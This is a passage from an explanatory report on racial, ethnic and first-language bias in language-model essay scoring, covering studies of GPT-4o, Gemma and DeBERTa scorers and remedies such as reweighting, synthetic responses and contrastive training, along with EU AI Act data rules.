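Prompted models need a different analysis because their developers may use no graded essays. The Hechinger Report describes an unpublished 2024 study in which Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS asked GPT-4o to score 13,121 argumentative essays by US students in grades 8 to 12. The essays came from the public collection that Kwako and Ormerod used. GPT-4o received the same scoring guide as the human raters, but no graded examples and no information about the students' race.

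GPT-4o gave much lower scores than the human raters, averaging 2.8 compared with their 3.7. Its scores were about 0.9 points lower for White, Black and Hispanic students and about 1.1 points lower for Asian American students, whose average was 3.2 instead of 4.3 but still the highest of any group. Johnson and Zhang considered the extra reduction for Asian American students too large to ignore but did not know its cause.

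One possible cause is that GPT-4o gave few high scores. Human raters gave 732 essays a 6, while GPT-4o gave only three. Asian American students averaged 0.6 points above the overall average in the human scores and 0.4 points above it in GPT-4o's. A scorer that shrank all differences by a third, regardless of ethnicity, would have the same effect. It would also be expected to lower White students' scores slightly more than those of Black and Hispanic students, whose average human scores are about 0.3 points lower in the full collection. But that difference would be only about 0.1 points, and rounding could partly hide it, so the published averages can't confirm or rule out this explanation. Comparing essays with the same human score would be a better test.

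Older scorers have sometimes erred in the opposite direction. According to The Hechinger Report, a BERT-based scorer from a 2021 competition gave Asian American students higher scores on a reading test than human raters did. XLNet also slightly favoured Asian students on persuasive essays. If something in these students' writing causes the errors, its effect must depend on the model, the task or both.

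A later test of GPT-4o found little bias. In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) had the model score about 5,200 argumentative essays by middle and high school students. This time the instructions included a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that had received it. GPT-4o's average for Asian and Pacific Islander students did not differ significantly from the human average. For most other groups the difference was statistically significant but small. English learners scored 0.34 standard deviations below other students, a gap the researchers considered too small to matter in practice and in line with the human scores.

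They used a lenient standard, though, treating a difference as important only if it reached 0.5 standard deviations, five times the usual warning level for a scorer's bias. In several comparisons, they also looked only at gaps between groups in GPT-4o's own scores, which cannot separate bias from real differences in writing.

Burleigh and colleagues were more concerned that GPT-4o gave too many 3s and 4s. According to the instructions, 0.61% of essays had earned a 6, which would be about 32 essays in this set, but GPT-4o gave no 6s. Average scores can look fair when a model does this, even though the strongest writers in every group lose credit.

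The two studies used the same model but found different results for Asian students. They also used different essays and instructions, so we cannot tell what caused the different results. If the graded examples caused them, a developer could reduce the penalty without retraining the model.

### Eleven first languages on the TOEFL

The most detailed evidence on composition comes from the July 2026 study *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*. The Gemma model it tested worked from written instructions but had also been fine-tuned on 480 graded essays from two TOEFL questions. The researcher then tested the model on 12,100 essays about eight other questions, 1,100 from each of 11 first-language groups.

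The public data include only an official band for each essay (low, medium or high), while Gemma scored in half points. The study therefore measured how far each group's scores were above or below the average for essays in the same official band. The table lists this offset in standard deviations, each group's number of training essays, and its share of essays in the high band.

| First language | Score offset | Training essays | Official high band |
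|---|---|---|---|
| German | +0.55 | 26 | 61.2% |
| French | +0.32 | 23 | 41.8% |
| Hindi | +0.29 | 13 | 58.4% |
| Spanish | +0.11 | 52 | 41.6% |
| Turkish | −0.01 | 9 | 35.8% |
| Italian | −0.01 | 5 | 28.5% |
| Telugu | −0.10 | 7 | 31.5% |
| Chinese | −0.23 | 83 | 25.0% |
| Arabic | −0.24 | 30 | 18.1% |
| Japanese | −0.34 | 50 | 17.1% |
| Korean | −0.34 | 56 | 23.0% |

The languages ranked in a similar order in all three bands, with speakers of the four European languages scoring higher than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was 0.33 points for medium-band essays, 0.30 for high-band and 0.21 for low-band. This could have serious consequences for strong writers. Gemma put 85.6% of German speakers' high-band essays in the high band, but only 51.6% of Japanese speakers'.

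The number of training essays from a language group correlated negatively with the group's offset (−0.43), though the correlation was not statistically significant. If scarcity in the fine-tuning sample had caused under-scoring, the correlation should have been positive. Chinese speakers wrote the most training essays and still scored below average, while Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers but had opposite offsets. With only 11 languages, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.82 to +0.23, so a weak effect of scarcity is possible but a strong one is unlikely.

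The offsets follow the groups' official results much more closely, with a correlation of 0.94 with the share of high-band essays. Hindi speakers fit this pattern well, although Hindi is not a European language. The pattern probably arises because the bands are wide. German speakers' medium-band essays may be mostly near the top of the band and Japanese speakers' nearer the middle, in which case the difference in Gemma's scores would be justified.

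A rough calculation suggests that this explains part of the gap. It assumes that scores in each region follow a bell curve that matches the region's official bands, and that rater error makes up a fifth of the variance. Among essays in the same band, the European group's true scores would then be higher than the East Asian group's by about 0.11 points in the low band, 0.17 in the medium band and 0.27 in the high band. That is about half of Gemma's gap in the low and medium bands and most of it in the high band. These shares are on the high side because the calculation also assumes that Gemma's scores follow true quality exactly. Some bias therefore seems likely, but it is probably much smaller than the raw offsets.

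The study also cites work by Liu, Qi and Lu, who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 2,640 essays from the same public collection. Their model scored all four language groups they tested too high, with the largest error, 0.29 standard deviations, for German speakers. Two models with different fine-tuning samples favoured the same group. The common cause could be something in the German speakers' essays, the official bands or the text that both models learned from before fine-tuning.

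### Is pretraining text the source?

The Hechinger Report suggests that bias may come from pretraining text, the material a language model is first trained on. It notes that the model behind ChatGPT learned from 300 billion words that included racist falsehoods and writers' implicit prejudices. Pretraining text could cause representation bias if it contains too little writing by teenagers and English learners, so that the model treats their phrasing as a sign of weakness. Or it may contain plenty of writing by or about a group but associate that group with poor work, in which case more text of the same kind would not help.

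Neither explanation has direct support from the essay studies. Outsiders cannot measure how much of GPT-4o's pretraining text came from Asian American teenagers. Gemma's settings are public but its pretraining text is not, so the TOEFL study could rule out a strong effect of the 480 fine-tuning essays but could not test the effect of the far larger pretraining text. A lack of pretraining text by Korean and Japanese learners would fit the TOEFL results, but so would a real difference in quality within the bands or a preference for sentence patterns that German and English share.

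Changing the instructions cannot settle the question either. If graded examples removed GPT-4o's penalty for Asian American students, the penalty might have come from poor instructions, or from a pretraining bias that the examples corrected. A more direct test would continue pretraining one copy of an open model such as Gemma on ungraded text by the writers who seem to be at a disadvantage, and a second copy on the same amount of text by other writers. Researchers would then fine-tune both copies in the same way and have them score the same essays. If the gap shrank only in the first copy, the scarcity of those writers' text in pretraining would be a credible cause.

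Any such test should use current models. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and Gemma 3 in 2025, so models released in 2026 may not make the same errors. The test would also need more precise human scores than the three TOEFL bands. The July 2026 study recommends obtaining the original ratings or having people rescore a sample of the essays, which would show how much of the gap between language groups is bias.

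## What adding minority responses reveals about the cause

A remedy for scarce training data can also test whether scarcity caused the bias, as long as it changes only the scarce data. Some remedies would work whatever the cause. For example, *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* describes statistical models that minimise the difference between each group's average human and machine scores. These models would close the gap whether it came from scarcity, drift towards common scores or badly chosen features, so a developer could not tell from the result which was responsible.

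The remedies in the table act on the training sample or on how much each response counts.

| Remedy | What it changes in training | When it should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more responses | The group's count, share and variety of wording | Raters are biased, or the new responses include hardly any top answers |
| Copy existing responses | The group's share | The model already fits the few responses it has |
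| Weight responses more heavily | The group's share | As for copying |
| Protect the worst-off group | The group's share, adjusted as training goes on | The model fits every training response, or the group's errors are mostly noise |
| Generate synthetic responses | Count and share, plus whatever variety the generator can produce | The text does not resemble the group's writing, or does not deserve its score |

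### What each remedy should do

Collecting real responses is the most direct test but also the most expensive, because English learners rarely earn top scores. On the median California question, people would have to score about 530 new responses by English learners, or about 3,700 from a random sample of all students, to find 20 more top-scoring responses by English learners.

Copying a minority group's existing responses takes little effort. Including each response five times has the same effect on the average loss as giving it a weight of 5, so copying and weighting are nearly the same remedy. Neither adds new wording to the training data. Both should help if limited model capacity, a penalty on large parameters or early stopping has made the model fit the larger group better, since the problem is then the smaller group's share of the data.

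Weights can also correct the mix of scores. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) uses this formula for models that predict whether a student will get the next question right:

weight ∝ (group's share × score's share) ÷ share of responses with both that group and that score

Suppose a quarter of all California responses earn the top score of 2. Each top-scoring response by an English learner then gets a weight of about 6.6, and each one by another student gets about 0.9. The weighted sample has the same mix of scores in both groups, so the model can no longer reduce its loss by treating an English learner's phrasing as a sign of a low score. If the bias comes from that shortcut, these weights should reduce it. But a flexible network often fits all its training responses with or without the weights, and when the errors are already close to zero, multiplying them by 6.6 has little effect.

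Worst-group training, known technically as group distributionally robust optimisation, chooses the model that minimises the largest of the groups' average losses instead of the overall average loss (*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, 2026). In the one-feature regression described earlier, this would give the same line as a balanced sample. The smaller group's mean squared error would fall from 0.69 to 0.20, while the larger group's would rise from 0.02 to 0.20.

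For the California test, the groups could be the six combinations of English learner status and score. *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that worst-group training uses such combinations to resist misleading correlations and does not directly pursue equal outcomes between groups. An average loss over five responses is also a poor guide to how the model will do on new ones, and Sagawa and colleagues found that flexible networks needed a strong penalty or early stopping before the method helped. If raters disagree more about one group's answers, that group's loss may stay the highest whatever the model does, so training would keep sacrificing accuracy on other groups to try to reduce errors it cannot fix. No published study appears to have tested worst-group training on automated scoring.

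### Twenty more top answers on the California test

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of scarcity in February 2026. They used the five science questions and 1% training samples described earlier, and repeated every experiment with 10 random seeds.

Without added minority responses, the scorer widened the gap between the groups' shares of top scores on all five questions. Bias amplification, the machine's gap minus the human gap, ranged from 0.0073 to 0.0156, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the existing gap, and was significantly above zero on every question (p < 0.01). The gap in average scores also widened on all five, by 0.003 to 0.028 points, whereas an imprecise scorer that cannot tell the groups apart usually narrows it.

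More than nine-tenths of the machine's top-score gap was therefore already in the human scores. The remainder could still matter a great deal to strong English learners. On the question where they earned the fewest top scores, only about 2.4% of their responses deserved a 2. The average amplification over the five questions was 0.012. If an amplification of that size came entirely from responses that deserved a 2, half of those responses would lose the top score on that question, and a tenth would lose it on the question where English learners earned the most top scores.

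The researchers then added 20 top-scoring English learner responses to each training sample, in one of four ways:

- *Real* responses came from the 99% of the training data that they had set aside.
- *Copies* repeated top-scoring English learner responses already in the sample.
- *Paraphrases* were GPT-4o's rewrites of those same responses.
- *Synthetic* responses came from their own method, BRIDGE.

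BRIDGE pairs an English learner's response with a top-scoring answer by another student. GPT-4o then rewrites the science from the top-scoring answer in the English learner's phrasing. A separate classifier estimates the probability that a real student wrote each result, and BRIDGE keeps those above 0.6 and gives each a score of 2.

Twenty is a large addition because the samples originally held only about 5 to 26 such responses. The table shows bias amplification per 1,000 students, so a value of 10 means the top-score gap grew by one percentage point. Each figure is the mean over 10 runs, plus or minus the standard deviation.

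| Added | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Dataset 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.7 ± 8.1 | 13.2 ± 3.9 | 7.3 ± 6.6 | 15.6 ± 12.6 | 13.5 ± 10.2 | 11.9 |
| Real | 2.5 ± 9.3 | 8.8 ± 7.2 | 3.4 ± 13.0 | 17.0 ± 9.2 | 13.1 ± 4.3 | 9.0 |
| Copies | 10.7 ± 5.4 | 12.1 ± 3.8 | 3.6 ± 11.1 | 20.0 ± 6.9 | 11.9 ± 5.4 | 11.7 |
| Paraphrases | 8.2 ± 9.4 | 13.2 ± 2.4 | 7.5 ± 10.9 | 22.3 ± 6.9 | 14.2 ± 2.7 | 13.1 |
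| Synthetic | −1.4 ± 8.5 | 9.7 ± 5.6 | 3.1 ± 8.0 | 17.0 ± 5.0 | 5.0 ± 8.7 | 6.7 |

Adding synthetic responses reduced amplification on four questions but not on Dataset 4. Adding real responses lowered average amplification by a third to three-quarters on Datasets 1 to 3, made hardly any difference on Dataset 5, and did not help on Dataset 4. None of the additions changed overall accuracy much.

### How far the results support scarcity

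The most informative comparison is between copies and real responses, although Wang and colleagues included copies mainly as a baseline. Both additions raise the share of top-scoring English learner responses by the same amount, but only real responses add new wording. Adding copies barely changed average amplification. This is consistent with the idea that the training data contained too few of the ways English learners express good answers. It counts against the idea that the scorer had simply learned to associate English learners with low scores, since 20 copies with a score of 2 should have weakened that association too.

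The evidence is thin, though, because results varied so much from run to run. Adding real responses lowered average amplification by 2.9 per 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 6.4 if the runs are treated as independent. That range includes both no effect and the removal of half the amplification. Synthetic responses lowered it by 5.2, with an interval from about 2.0 to 8.4, so some effect is likely. On individual questions, the same calculation gives a clear result only for synthetic responses on Dataset 1. Wang and colleagues also report a significant reduction on Dataset 5 (p < 0.01), but they may have paired runs that used the same seed. They do not specify whether each run drew a new 1% sample. If all ten used the same one, the standard deviations understate how much the results would vary between samples.

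Adding 20 real top-scoring English learner responses brings a question's total to only about 25 to 46, so if scarcity were the cause, we would expect a partial improvement. For a stronger test, the researchers could add 50, then 200, then all of the roughly 500 to 2,500 such responses per question in the set-aside data. If amplification on Dataset 4 stayed at 16 per 1,000 with all of them added, scarcity could not be the main cause on that question.

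Synthetic responses did better than real ones on average, although Wang and colleagues had treated real data as the upper bound. The difference could be due to chance, since it averages only 2.3 per 1,000, with a standard error of 1.6. They suggest that BRIDGE teaches the model more directly that phrasing should not affect the score, because it puts familiar content into English learners' phrasing. If so, part of the benefit comes from the contrast between answers with similar content but different phrasing, and a developer could get that part without collecting more responses.

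Bias amplification also falls when a scorer gives English learners' weaker answers too much credit. Synthetic responses could encourage this because they all combine English learner phrasing with a score of 2. Wang and colleagues report only the total, without separating this error from the under-scoring of strong answers, so a total near zero could hide both. Their conclusion that the scorer no longer under-predicts high-scoring English learners on Dataset 1 is therefore stronger than this total supports.

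The automatic scores add to this worry. If GPT-4o dropped half of an explanation while changing the phrasing, the scorer would learn that an incomplete answer by an English learner deserves full marks. The filter would not catch this, because it checks only whether a response looks like a real student's work. It seemed to remove some poor text, though. On Dataset 3, where spot checks suggested that fewer of the generated responses were good, amplification was 7.3 per 1,000 with nothing added, 7.1 with unfiltered responses and 3.1 with filtered ones. On Dataset 2 the filter made almost no difference.

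Three further additions to the training data would make the cause clearer. Adding twenty top-scoring answers by other students would show whether more top-scoring answers help regardless of who wrote them. Adding twenty randomly chosen English learner responses would show whether the data has too little of the group's writing overall or only too few of its top-scoring answers. Adding twenty synthetic responses that deserve a 0 but are phrased like the earlier ones would show whether the scorer learns to ignore that phrasing or to reward it.

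### Reweighting essays by second-language writers

Fan and Yun (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, tested weighting on essays in a small study. They merged two public collections, one mostly by native English speakers and one entirely by English learners, and fine-tuned DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. Among essays with human scores above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the model's scores were 0.103 lower for second-language writers than for native speakers, relative to the human scores. Giving second-language writers' essays about 6.5 times as much weight reduced this gap only to 0.094, a fall of 8.7%. Because each method was run only three times, even this small reduction could be due to chance.

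These writers produced about a third of the merged essays. If the weight applied to all of them, they counted for three times as much as native speakers in training, yet most of the gap remained. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from the group having too small a share of the training data. A shortage of their top essays could still be a cause, because weighting adds no new essays.

Another method did better with the same essays. It trained the network to represent essays similarly if they had almost the same score but came from different groups, and differently if their scores were far apart. The gap fell by 40%, to 0.062, although scores overall became slightly too low. Like BRIDGE, this method emphasizes good answers that are phrased differently. If the result holds up, the sample already contained much of the necessary information, but ordinary training did not use it.

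But the merged data make all these figures hard to interpret. About two-thirds of the second-language essays came from the second collection, whose scores measure language proficiency. A high score there may not mean the same thing as in the first collection, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the collections rather than between the groups.

### Essays generated for racial and ethnic groups

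Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, tried synthetic data on a larger scale at ETS. They used 12,875 essays on seven topics from the public collection of persuasive writing, reserving 2,000 for validation. White students wrote 47% of the training essays and Asian students wrote 4%.

The researchers gave GPT-4 or GPT-4o five real essays by students from one group, all with the same score. They asked the model to guess the writers' race or ethnicity, then write new essays in that style that would earn the same score. They sorted the results by whether the guess was right. They left out the essays generated from White students' writing and used the rest to train four scorers, all small versions of DeBERTa.

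The table gives each group's SMD, which is positive when the machine scored the group too high.

| Training data | Essays added | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White | Overall QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' essays only | 0 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.826 |
| With GPT-4, right guess | 1,249 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.826 |
| With GPT-4, wrong guess | 2,764 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.829 |
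| With GPT-4o, right guess | 1,182 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.825 |
| With GPT-4o, wrong guess | 3,035 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.833 |

In Badola and colleagues' study, adding generated essays reduced over-scoring for every group but did not visibly improve fairness between groups. They conclude that the essays can reduce bias, but the original scorer had over-scored every group by about the same amount, so there was little bias between groups to remove. Every group's SMD moved towards zero, and White students' SMD fell as much as the others', although the researchers had added no essays for them. The difference between the highest and lowest SMD was 0.03 before the additions and 0.03 to 0.07 after them.

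Agreement with human raters offers slightly more support for scarcity. QWK was 0.836 for White students and between 0.806 and 0.811 for the other groups. Adding the essays that GPT-4o guessed wrongly raised it to 0.834 for Asian students and 0.825 for Black students. However, the validation set contained only 98 essays by Asian students, so their QWK has a standard error of about 0.035. The researchers also chose the best version of each scorer using the same validation set on which they reported its results, and they don't report how much results varied between runs.

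Essays based on a wrong guess worked at least as well as those based on a right one. This suggests that imitating a particular group's style did not cause the improvements, though the wrong-guess sets were also more than twice as large. The essays generated from White students' writing would have made a good control, because if adding them had lowered every group's SMD in the same way, minority representation could not have been the reason. Badola and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which properties of the text caused the improvements.

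### Could generated text caricature a group?

In the instructions printed in an earlier version of their paper, Badola and colleagues told the model to write "according to the style of that race/ethnicity". The obvious objection is that no such style exists, since students of one ethnicity differ in region, schooling, first language and much else. A language model may produce a stereotype instead. A scorer trained on that stereotype might score stereotyped responses accurately but still misjudge the real students it was supposed to help.

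The models' guesses give some grounds for concern. GPT-4 guessed Asian most often and GPT-4o guessed White most often, in similar proportions whichever group had written the examples. About a third of the usable essays came with a correct guess, compared with the fifth expected if the guesses were unrelated to the examples. Much of what the models treated as a group's style must therefore have come from somewhere other than the five example essays.

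The generated essays had a smaller gap between groups in length, the only feature the study measured. Real training essays averaged 463 words for Asian students and 366 for Black students. GPT-4's essays averaged between 244 and 269 words for both groups, even though the instructions asked for a length similar to that of the real essays. The more even mix of scores among the generated essays may explain part of this. Length doesn't show whether the wording was stereotyped, and newer models may do better than GPT-4 and GPT-4o on both length and wording.

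This objection applies less to BRIDGE, because it borrows phrasing from an actual response and does not rely on GPT-4o to generate an English learner's phrasing unaided. But as Wang and colleagues point out, language models also tend to smooth out unusual phrasing. English learners also have many different first languages. If GPT-4o kept only the most recognisable errors, all 20 responses might sound alike. Developers could check for this by comparing the variety in real and synthetic responses, and by testing the scorer on real answers from speakers of different first languages.

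### The cost of discarding majority responses

A developer can also balance a sample by discarding responses from the larger group. Zhang and colleagues explain the trade-off by comparing it to survey sampling, where equal numbers from each group guarantee a minimum precision for every group but do not give the best estimate for the whole population. In their experiment, described earlier, balancing the groups left fairness much the same, but most of the weakest predictions of true scores came from the balanced versions.

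The balanced samples were also much smaller than the random ones, so the benefit of balance and the harm of having less data could have cancelled out, leaving no visible change. A random sample of the same size as the balanced one would have separated the two effects. Guo and colleagues kept the totals equal, but could not tell whether their balanced scorer was fairer or only stricter.

Discarding responses to balance the groups loses far more data if the sample must also balance score levels. Taking equal numbers from both groups at each of the three scores would cut Wang and colleagues' samples from about 1,400 responses to between 30 and 156. Weighting produces the same shares without losing any data, so discarding makes sense mainly when the smaller group already has thousands of responses at every score level and the developer wants to save computing time.

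### The EU's requirement of representative data

The EU's AI Act will soon require many developers to consider these choices. It treats systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* guidance includes AI grading of tests that count towards a final evaluation. The amended text on the Commission's *Article 10* page requires training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the groups the system is meant to assess, and developers must look for and address biases and gaps. An amendment delayed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Article 10 sets no minimum count or share, so it is unclear whether a sample would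 comply if it matched the population but contained only five top-scoring answers by language learners. *Article 4a*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets developers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to correct bias only if they cannot do so with other data, including synthetic data.
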